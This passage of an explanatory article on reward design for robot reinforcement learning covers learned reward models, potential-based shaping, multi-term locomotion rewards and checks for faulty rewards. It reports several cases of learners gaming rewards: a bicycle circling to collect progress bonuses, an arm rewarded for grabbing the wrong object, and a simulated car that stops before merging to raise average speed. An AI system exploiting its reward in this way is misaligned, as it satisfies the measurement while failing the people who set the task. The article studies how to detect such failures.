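| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person gave one reward per attempt, marking it as a success or failure. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person made at least 86 decisions per task. That isn't much work for someone who is already there to reset the scene. On these two tasks, RoboReward saved a little labour and produced a worse policy. It would save more if the robot could practise unattended or learn hundreds of tasks.

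*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with comparisons in a model trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For a successful demonstration, training assumes that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no such obvious scale, but the model can still learn that it is worse than a successful one. Nobody has to label these pairs by hand. The team also played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work.

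In one test, the model had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for a reversed one. On robots and scenes outside the training data, a version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly.

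On a real arm, training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model reached 55% on the same task. It often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. So a policy can exploit a general reward model much as it can exploit a classifier trained on 80 images. On a task with two stages, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it.

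Each team found that its own model worked best, and the teams used different robots and tasks, so independent tests would be more convincing. Robometer automatically detected when an attempt had succeeded, but a person still had to put the objects back.

### What a camera cannot show

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct information about contact forces, the stability of a grasp or how far a material gives under pressure. It can detect a problem with any of these only once its effects are visible. A video of a gripper holding a glass just tightly enough could look identical to one of a gripper almost breaking it. The people who rated videos of simulated care tasks in the study described earlier had the same limitation.

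Human comparisons don't solve this problem if people see only video. HumanScore takes the simulator's contact forces as input, but it learned to predict the choices of people who could see sliding feet and not the forces on them. The model can therefore use force to predict which movements look bad, but it has no basis for penalising a hard landing that looks fine.

In some tasks, the effect of force is visible at the end. When Luo and colleagues trained an arm to insert a memory card, too much force could tilt the card in the gripper, and too little left it partly out of the slot. A classifier could therefore reward the right outcome without measuring force. They also tested the assembled motherboard by starting the computer, since the images might have missed some damage.

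Luo and colleagues' policies could also receive force readings from the arm as input, even though the reward came from images. A policy can use these readings to adjust its grip or pressure, but it is not rewarded for being gentle unless gentleness affects whether the task succeeds.

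## Writing reward terms and weights by hand

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide which ones to reward and by how much. A sparse reward requires the fewest decisions, but the robot must first succeed by chance, which can be very unlikely.

Suppose opening a door takes ten correct choices in a row, and a robot moving at random makes each one with probability 0.1. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. At 50 seconds per attempt, one robot would need about 16,000 years on average to earn its first reward. Running 4,096 simulated robots at once would reduce this to about four years, or less if the simulator runs faster than real time.

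If each correct choice earned its own reward, the robot could learn the choices one by one. Each would take ten tries on average, so about a hundred tries might be enough for all ten. This comparison overstates the advantage of dense rewards, because it assumes that the robot never forgets a choice, that the designer knows the right ten in advance, and that the door opens in only one way. But the gap is so wide that even a clumsy dense reward can let a robot learn something when it would otherwise learn nothing.

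*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) defines a sparse reward as one value for reaching the goal and another for every other step. The second value doesn't have to be zero. For example, a penalty of 1 per step favours fast policies, but it doesn't distinguish a step towards the goal from a step away from it.

### Bonuses for progress

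Designers usually add a shaping term F to the original reward R, so the learner maximises R + F. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on a 1999 paper, both titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how an obvious choice for F, a bonus for moving closer to the goal, can go wrong.

In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move forward along the row but no extra penalty for moving back. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1 point. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 106 points, while going back and forth for 1,000 steps earns 500.

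Discounting can hide this fault. With γ at 0.99, going back and forth forever earns about 51 points and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy still heads for the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 changes these totals to about 501 and 106, so going back and forth earns more than the direct ride.

Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner exploited such a bonus. They rewarded it for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot football, where rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

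### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a shaping term that removes the profit from such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. A move from state s to state s' then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the bicycle's four positions. Without discounting, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3 points, but a move back now brings an extra penalty of 3. The shaping terms cancel over a round trip, leaving only the original penalty of 2 points.

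The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The move into each intermediate state adds γᵗΦ(sₜ), and the move out of it subtracts the same amount. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot starts. The policy does not control the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and a policy that was 5 points better than another remains 5 points better.

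Minitaur's distance rewards cancelled in the same way, but their sum had to depend on the final position because the designers wanted the robot to travel far. In potential-based shaping, the final state must not affect the total shaping reward, since the original reward already expresses the goal.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues prove that the shaping term doesn't change which policies are optimal, even if the potential is badly chosen. They also prove that any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

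A good potential estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from each state. In one of the paper's test problems, a learner crosses a grid, losing 1 point per attempted move, and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten moves from the goal has a potential of −12.5. The learner loses roughly 12.5 points getting from there to the goal.

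### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem depends on how episodes end. If time runs out while the bicycle is at the position with a potential of 9, it ends with 9 more points than it would at the far end of the row. Müller and Kudenko therefore require a potential of zero in every final state, including one where a time limit stops the episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also notes that finite episodes leave an extra term in the return, which the 1999 setting does not cover. Heavy discounting makes the problem negligible in long episodes. With γ at 0.99, a final potential of 9 adds about 0.0004 points after 1,000 steps.

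The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Many algorithms store Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each possible action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose Q-values start at the potential. The benefit of shaping therefore depends on the learner's initial estimates.

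Müller and Kudenko showed on a 25 by 25 grid that the effect of reward shaping can depend on the learner's initial Q-values. They used the best possible potential, the true value of each square, so every optimal move gave a reward of exactly 0 and every other move gave less. When all the Q-values started at 0, the learner found the route quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If Q-values start too high, every untried action looks better than the ones already tried. If they start too low, a poor action can look good just because the learner tried it first.

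Small steps cause another difficulty. When γ is below 1 and potentials are positive, a move towards the goal earns a negative bonus if it raises the potential by less than

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 9, the threshold is about 0.09. A robot that acts 100 times a second may make less progress than that in a single step. The total over the episode is still correct, but the shaping term is negative for these small steps even when they bring the robot closer to its goal.

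The theorem also implies that adding F does not fix any fault in the original reward, R. If kicking a door is the best way to open it under R, it is still the best way under R + F.

### Testing it on a humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared direct and potential-based shaping for training a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run. The robot's arms stayed fixed, so the policy controlled only the ten leg joints. The team first tuned a baseline reward with eight terms. Two rewarded matching the commanded speeds, and six penalised jerky motion, effort, reaching the robot's limits and ending the episode early.

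They then added three shaping terms that rewarded keeping the torso upright, the torso 0.6 metres above the ground and the legs symmetrical. In the direct version, good posture earned points at every step. The potential-based version turned the same formulas into potentials, so only changes in posture earned or lost points. The team trained ten policies with each version and ten with the baseline alone.

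Potential-based shaping produced marginally higher baseline scores and reached them slightly sooner. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. Without shaping terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often failed in turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the position of the legs.

The difference was clearer when the team multiplied the weights of the shaping terms by factors from 0.1 to 10, which affected the potential-based version much less than the direct one. High weights on the direct terms made the policy run worse to maintain its posture. The term for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version kept the torso at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the hand-picked target, while the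 potential-based version ran with it at 0.639 metres.

However, the direct version followed the commanded speed most closely. Jeon and colleagues also had to give up the formal guarantee, because discounting the potentials made learning unstable. They set γ to 1 in the shaping terms, although the training algorithm used 0.99. With γ at 0.99 in the shaping formula, a robot that kept a perfect posture, with a potential of 1, would have lost 0.01 points at every step, a hundred times a second. The main argument for potential-based shaping on humanoids is therefore that it makes tuning easier, and the evidence here comes from one simulated robot and one task.

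### Fifteen terms for a walking robot

Potential-based terms can't replace every hand-written term. Suppose a designer makes the potential fall as motor torque rises. The robot would lose reward when torque rose and regain it when torque fell, so straining the motors throughout the episode would barely lower its total reward. To discourage strain, a torque penalty has to change which policy is best. Rewards for walking robots consist largely of such penalties.

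A common example of a hand-written reward comes from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues' *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) listed the 15 terms of one version of this reward in a table in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They wanted to replace it with a reward learned from recordings of a dog, so they had reason to stress its complexity.

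Two of the terms reward the robot for following a commanded speed and rate of turn. The other 13 control the style of movement; without them, the simulated robot moved by violently vibrating its legs. Penalties on vertical speed, roll and pitch speed, and tilt keep the body from bouncing and rocking. Penalties on torque, joint acceleration, and sudden changes in the commands make the motion smoother and less wasteful.

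Four more terms protect the robot by penalising joint angles below their lower limit, joint angles above their upper limit, excessive torques and excessive contact forces. Another term penalises contact on any part except the feet, to discourage the robot from knocking its knees or shins, and another penalises episodes that end early. The remaining term rewards long steps, which Rudin and colleagues added because long steps look better.

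Copying the 15 formulas exactly as Escontrela and colleagues print them gives a different reward from the one in the original paper. In that paper, Rudin and colleagues list only nine terms and square quantities such as torque and roll speed. Escontrela and colleagues leave out those squares, as well as a divisor of 0.25 in the two speed-tracking terms.

Some weights also differ, such as the one for collisions, which is 0.001 in the original paper and 1 in the later table. A sample configuration for the original team's software, in Context7's *legged gym*, matches the later table's weights for seven terms, including collisions, so the table probably follows the released code rather than the paper.

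The limit penalties contain a more serious misprint. For a joint that can turn from −1 to 1 radian, the two joint-limit terms as printed give a total reward of 20 points anywhere inside that range and 22 points at 1.2 radians, which rewards breaking the limit. Swapping the minimum and maximum operations gives a penalty of 2 points at 1.2 radians and none inside the range. Jeon and colleagues print their own torque-limit penalty in this corrected form.

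The calculation below uses the tabulated weights, with the squares, the divisor and the limit penalties corrected. It is for a robot with 12 joints at one moment of a reasonably good walk. The input values are invented but plausible.

| Term | Weight | Value at this step | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 1.0 | error 0.1 m/s, score 0.961 | +0.961 |
| Matching the commanded rate of turn | 0.5 | error 0.1 rad/s, score 0.961 | +0.480 |
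| Vertical speed, squared | −2 | 0.1² = 0.01 | −0.020 |
| Roll and pitch speed, squared | −0.05 | 0.5² = 0.25 | −0.0125 |
| Tilt, squared | −0.01 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | −0.000025 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | 12 × 10² = 1,200 | −0.012 |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | 12 × 100² = 120,000 | −0.030 |
| Changes in commands, squared | −0.01 | 12 × 0.1² = 0.12 | −0.0012 |
| Contacts other than the feet | −1 | 0 | 0 |
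| Early end of the episode | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joints below their lower limits | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Joints above their upper limits | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque above its limit | −0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact force above its limit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time in the air for raised feet | 1.0 | 2 × 0.1 s = 0.2 | +0.200 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.565** |

The score for matching a speed is exp(−error²/0.25), so an error of 0.1 gives exp(−0.04), or 0.961. Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds. The robot would then receive about 0.031 points for this step, or 1.57 points for a second of similar walking.

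The weights range from 10 down to 0.00000025, a factor of 40 million, mostly because the measured quantities differ so much in scale. In this step, the penalties subtract only 0.076 points in total. If the legs began to shake with accelerations of 1,000 rad/s² instead of 100, the acceleration penalty alone would rise from 0.03 to 3 points, more than twice what the robot earns for following its commands. If the penalty didn't square the acceleration, the same shaking would subtract less than 0.001 points and have practically no effect.

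### Why the weights do not carry over

A weight is meaningful only alongside the units and formula of its term. In the table, exceeding the contact-force limit by 10 newtons subtracts 10 points from the reward, but if a programmer recorded force in kilonewtons, the same weight would subtract only 0.01. Measuring joint angles in degrees instead of radians would multiply a squared angle by almost 3,300.

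The robot's size matters even when the units stay the same. Rudin and colleagues used the same reward for two versions of the ANYmal robot and for an ANYmal carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties and changed some control settings. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot to get it to walk.

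Rudin and colleagues lowered the weight on the torque penalty for the A1, although a simple scaling rule would have raised it. If one robot has a quarter of the mass of another and legs of the same length, its joints need roughly a quarter of the torque to hold it up. The penalty depends on the square of the torque, so it falls to about a sixteenth, and a designer would multiply its weight by about 16 to preserve the balance with the other reward terms. Rudin and colleagues don't explain why they lowered it, but other things changed at the same time, including the leg design and the model of the motors.

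The tolerance in the speed term also has to suit the robot's speed. A robot that stands still when the command is 1 metre per second scores only 0.02 out of 1. But Minitaur's final speed was 0.32 metres per second, and if that were the command, a robot that stood still would score 0.66.

The length of the control step affects reward terms differently. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) scales its weights automatically by the simulation's time step, which keeps a term such as speed tracking constant per second. A penalty on changes between successive commands still depends on the time step. If the controller runs twice as often during the same movement, each change halves and its square falls to a quarter, so the scaled penalty per second also falls to a quarter. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by dividing each change by the time step before squaring it.

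Other designers make their rewards less dependent on the robot. *SSR* (2026), a method for humanoids on difficult terrain, divides each joint's speed by its maximum and averages the squares over all the joints. The result lies between 0 and 1 on any robot that stays within its speed limits, however many joints it has. The reward still needs a target height for the body. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) applies one imitation method to a four-legged robot and two humanoids, but uses a separate list of weights for each robot.

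### Recent humanoid rewards

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms. They argue that so many terms make tuning difficult and training fragile, and they use fewer than ten. Like the quadruped reward, theirs encourages the robot to follow commanded speeds and penalises a tilting torso and abrupt commands. It also encourages the robot to stay upright, guides the height of each swinging foot, and discourages extreme poses, crossed feet and feet that point in different directions.

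Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward terms to train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and ran the policies on the physical robots. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Their results are good evidence that a short list of terms can work, but they did not compare it directly with a long one.

Seo and colleagues handle some of the missing terms elsewhere in the design. Instead of penalising contacts with parts other than the feet, as the quadruped reward does, they end the episode as soon as such a part touches the ground. They also set the range of each joint command from the joint's physical limits, although they later found that training could succeed without this. Besides the reward, they had to choose ranges for random pushes, friction values and masses, and a method that encourages symmetrical walking.

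They also increase the penalties during training, as episodes grow longer. An untrained humanoid falls almost immediately, and heavy penalties on its movements at that point make it harder to explore. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk while keeping its hands steady, starts negative rewards at half strength. It multiplies their strength by 0.9999 when episodes last under 0.4 seconds and by 1.0001 when they last over 2.1 seconds, up to full strength. Going from half to full takes about 6,900 increases. The designer no longer has to choose one fixed strength for the whole of training, but must choose a starting value, two time limits and two rates of change.

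Menlo's *Reward Design* lists 13 reward terms for the legs of its humanoid robot, Asimov, many of them adapted from open-source rewards. The robot's hardware determined many of the design choices. The ankles have a small range of movement, so the reward allows much less deviation there than at the knees. The feet are close together, which makes sideways balance harder, so the engineers added penalties for rotation of the pelvis and of the whole body.

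The limit on contact force is also specific to Asimov. Menlo penalises forces above about 350 newtons, to discourage stomping and protect the robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landings only above 1,100 newtons. With that limit, Asimov could land with more than three times the force Menlo intends without being penalised.

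Menlo's engineers report that changing the reward alone did not make the policy work on the physical robot. The policy became usable only after they made the simulator's motors, delays and sensor readings more like the real robot's.

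## How a poor reward damages training and how to detect it

An engineer can't tell immediately from a robot's bad behavior whether the reward is at fault. Menlo's humanoid, for instance, needed a more realistic simulator as well as a better reward. To help narrow down the cause, the engineer can check whether the return rises during training, whether the robot completes its task, and how it moves.

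### The return stays flat

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. Each attempt lasted up to 7.5 seconds and normally earned 1 point for success and nothing otherwise. Even in an easier version, where the arm started with the brick already in its gripper, the standard learning algorithm had made no visible progress after a million steps, or about 14 hours of simulated time.

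The team kept the sparse reward, though it would have been natural to blame it, and changed how often the algorithm updated its neural networks, from once per step of experience to 40 times. The first successful policies then appeared after 200,000 steps, or just under three hours.

Counting the successes in early attempts is a good first check. If there are none and the reward is sparse, starting some attempts closer to the goal can help. With all their improvements, Popov and colleagues needed fewer than 10 million steps to learn the full task from scratch, and about 1 million when attempts started from states that successful runs had passed through. If early attempts include successes and the return still doesn't rise, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause.

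Heavy penalties can also keep the return low. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm driven by 26 muscles on tasks such as pressing buttons and pointing (*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*). When the reward for these two tasks consisted of a completion bonus and an effort penalty, the arm did not move.

Suppose each early attempt incurs a 0.5-point penalty for effort and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning an 8-point bonus. The bonus adds only 0.008 points per attempt on average, so the algorithm learns to keep the arm still. The return rises to zero, the score for doing nothing, and stays there. An engineer can detect this problem before a long training run by comparing the return for doing nothing with the average return of a few hundred random attempts.

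### The return rises but the task fails

In Selder and colleagues' button task, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches a display. With a reward based only on the finger's distance from the correct button, the arm learned to find that button but touched it from the side instead of pressing it properly. Once the finger is touching the button, pressing it brings the finger hardly any closer, so it earns almost no extra reward. A successful press also brings up a new target, which is often farther away and so lowers the reward.

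The same thing happened in the cloth experiment described earlier, where a physical robot rewarded for its gripper's position failed to drape the cloth. A policy that exploits a success classifier also earns a rising return while failing the task.

A plot of the return can't reveal this failure, because the return looks normal. Engineers can catch it by plotting each reward term separately and counting completed tasks with a measurement that isn't part of the reward. If the distance term improves for hours but the arm completes no tasks, the reward probably lacks a term for something that happens after the arm reaches its target.

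*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a calculation that helps show whether the reward is causing bad behaviour. The engineer takes a recording of the behaviour, changes it as little as possible to make it acceptable, and calculates the return for both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward has a loophole. If the corrected version has a clearly higher return, the reward already favours the right behaviour and the learner has failed to find it, so rewriting the reward may waste time.

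### The task succeeds through unusable movement

Adding a completion bonus got Selder and colleagues' arm to press the buttons, but not always sensibly. With some versions of the distance term, it pressed the red button with the back of its hand or the base of its index finger, often after several tries. Similar faults affected the robot that kicked a simulated cabinet door open, the quadruped that moved by vibrating its legs, and the humanoid policies, discussed later, that scored well but moved unnaturally.

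Such movements survive because they earn nearly the same return as better ones. To find them, an engineer can record quantities that the reward leaves out, such as the peak contact force, the motor torques and the part of the body that touched the object. Watching the attempts with the highest returns, not just the failures, also helps. In Selder and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight on effort got rid of the back-of-hand presses, but too high a weight stopped the arm from reaching some buttons.

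### The policy works until conditions change

Two of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined penalise changing lanes. The penalty encourages steady driving in ordinary traffic, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is swerving. It was a rough substitute for safe driving, and it stops working when other people drive unpredictably.

A policy can also fail in new conditions because it has had too little practice in them, even if the reward is sound. The engineer can distinguish too little practice from a poor reward by calculating the return of the failed attempts. If the return drops when the robot fails, the reward reflects the failure, and training in more varied conditions may fix it. Shaping terms may also help, since without them Jeon and colleagues' simulated humanoid often failed while turning. If the return stays high, more practice with the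 same reward will probably reinforce the failure.

Knox and colleagues warn that adjusting a reward by trial and error makes this kind of failure more likely. A designer who tunes the weights by watching one learner in one setting may fit the reward to that learner and setting. They also suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning, so nobody has seen how the reward affects a policy after long training. Eight of the driving teams they contacted described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

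### When a more capable learner does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the effects of a faulty reward change as the learner becomes more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, none of which involved a robot. They paired each faulty reward with a "true" reward, which corresponds to the designer's standard F in the reward design problem. They then trained networks of very different sizes on the faulty rewards and measured how much true reward the networks earned.

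They sorted the faults into three classes. A reward with the wrong weights contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. A reward with the wrong concept measures something other than what the designer wants, such as the gripper's position instead of the cloth's. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. For example, a collision penalty might cover only a robot's knees.

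| Environment | Fault in the reward | Class | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
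| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

Three of the four rewards with wrong concepts did this kind of damage, compared with one of the four with wrong weights. Nine deliberately written cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to check what a term measures before spending days tuning its weight.

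One of the sudden drops involved a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, so its passengers never arrived. Suppose 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second when nobody merges, and at 18 while one car joins at 10. The average speed across all 21 cars is 17.6 metres per second if the car merges and 19.0 if it stops.

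Checking that the faulty reward usually rises and falls with the true one would not have ruled out such failures. The two were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues tested, with the merging car the only clear exception, and training on the faulty reward still sometimes did damage in the correlated cases.

Longer training, like larger networks, can lower the true reward. In the Atari game, larger networks did not cause this harm, but longer training on the reward that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A short training run can therefore fail to reveal a bad reward, which is a good reason to save policies throughout training and measure the success rate of each.

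Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies automatically, without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. Guessing would score 50%, and always rating problematic policies as more suspicious than acceptable ones would score 100%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. Because the scores varied so much between tasks, an engineer with a new robot wouldn't know which detector to trust.

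Later robot experiments show that policies exploit faulty rewards on hardware too. In one, a learned reward model gave an arm the top score for picking up the wrong object. But those experiments compared reward models rather than learners of different sizes, so they don't show whether the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw would also occur in a walking robot or an arm.

### Which terms an arm needs, and how precise the weights must be

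Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies, mostly to find out which parts of a reward matter. Their reward had three terms:

$$r_t = w_b\,b_t - w_d\,\frac{1 - e^{-10 d_t}}{10} - w_e\,E_t$$

Here b is 1 when the arm completes the task and 0 otherwise, d is the finger's distance from the target in metres, E is a measure of effort, and the three w's are weights. They tried other formulas for distance, and four for effort. In this version, the distance penalty at a weight of 1 never exceeds 0.1 per step, however far the finger is from the target.

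With no effort term, the results on four of the tasks were:

| Terms in the reward | Press a button (success) | Point at a target (success) | Type on a keyboard (wrong characters) | Park a toy car by joystick (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | under 25% | under 25% | over 75% | 0% |
| Distance only | under 25% | under 25% | over 75% | 40% |
| Both | nearly 100% | at least 90% | 10% or less | 100% |

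The arm rarely got close enough to earn a bonus when the reward had no distance term. When the bonus was removed instead, the arm approached the target but failed at the next step, such as pressing hard enough or keeping its finger in place for half a second. On the keyboard, it sometimes tried to press keys from below.

When the target moved, by contrast, a policy trained only on the bonus followed it accurately, because the bonus was available at every step the finger spent inside the target. Adding a bonus to the distance and effort terms generally made the tracking slightly worse.

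The arm needed no effort term for any of the tasks, so Selder and colleagues advise starting without one and adding it only if the movement is shaky or odd.

The weights had little effect on success across a wide range. In the button task, again without an effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 produced 100% success, while 0.25 was too low. Large weights only slowed training, with the policy settling after about 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at a weight of 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success.

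The effort weight needed more careful tuning. With the distance weight at 1 and the bonus at 8, effort weights of 2 or more tended to lower the success rate. Above 10, with three of the four effort formulas, the arm either failed the task or could press only the nearest button. Below 0.2, clumsy movements could persist. A simple penalty on the squared muscle commands worked across the widest range of weights.

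These results are encouraging for people who tune rewards, but they come from a simulated human arm and rewards with only three terms. A walking robot's reward has many penalties like the effort term. The robot can also fall over, and Selder and colleagues did not test penalties for failure. They trained most versions of the reward only three to seven times, and usually only once for versions without the distance term.

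### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Each of Selder and colleagues' policies could take 12 to 72 hours to train, so checking a reward before training can save days. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that need no training, and they applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check uses simple arithmetic to compare the returns of two imaginary scenarios. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the second, so it should have the higher return.

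The team behind CARLA, a driving simulator, used this reward in 2017:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

Each Δ is the change since the previous step. The distance covered along the route, d, is in metres, and the speed, v, is in kilometres per hour. Collision damage, c, runs from 0 to 1, according to Knox and colleagues. The variables s and o are the proportions of the car on the pavement and in the wrong lane.

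Suppose the route is a kilometre long, and halfway along it the car swerves fully into the other lane at 60 km/h and is wrecked. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for being in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

Since a metre of progress earns 1 point, 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the penalty for wrecking the car. If the car also incurs the wrong-lane penalty, about two metres of progress offset both. A safe arrival earns 1,003 points, so the reward ranks arriving above crashing. But if the car cannot arrive, driving until it crashes still scores higher than staying parked.

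Knox and colleagues could test nine rewards this way, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash does no real harm.

For the two that passed, they calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the chance of a safe arrival, the break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

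and G is the return for each outcome. One reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, gives about −31 for arriving after a 40-metre journey, −120 for staying parked until time runs out and −2,342 for crashing. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but the reward's formula and their final answer both require the larger penalty.) The break-even value of p is 0.962. That means about 25 safe journeys for every crash, or one crash per kilometre.

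This was the strictest of the nine rewards. A car would still score higher on average by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

The same equation can also show how large a penalty should be. For the CARLA reward to break even at one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about a million points, or 50 billion times the present penalty for a wrecked car. With a penalty that large, a learner that crashes constantly would probably learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, much as some humanoid rewards increase their penalties during training.

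The test also works for walking robots. In the 15-term quadruped reward described earlier, a reasonably good walk earns about 1.57 points per second, and ending the episode early subtracts 0.01. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second earns about 0.52 points per second, mostly for not turning. Walking for 10 seconds and then falling over therefore earns nearly 16 points, while standing safely for 20 seconds earns about 10. That may be fine in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but an engineer training a physical robot might want a much larger penalty for falling.

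Other checks on the list need no arithmetic. The designer can ask whether the reward omits anything that matters, such as passenger comfort, or counts something twice, as separate penalties for collisions and repair bills might. Knox and colleagues also recommend keeping shaping terms separate from the terms that express the objective. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping terms. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, eight used shaping terms, and none of the eight explained which terms were for shaping.

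### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Human comparisons can test a reward as well as train one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use them before training starts. A person ranks a set of recorded attempts, and a computer ranks the same attempts by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

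$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the computer's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's τ, which Liang and colleagues used to test Robometer. Both range from −1 to 1.

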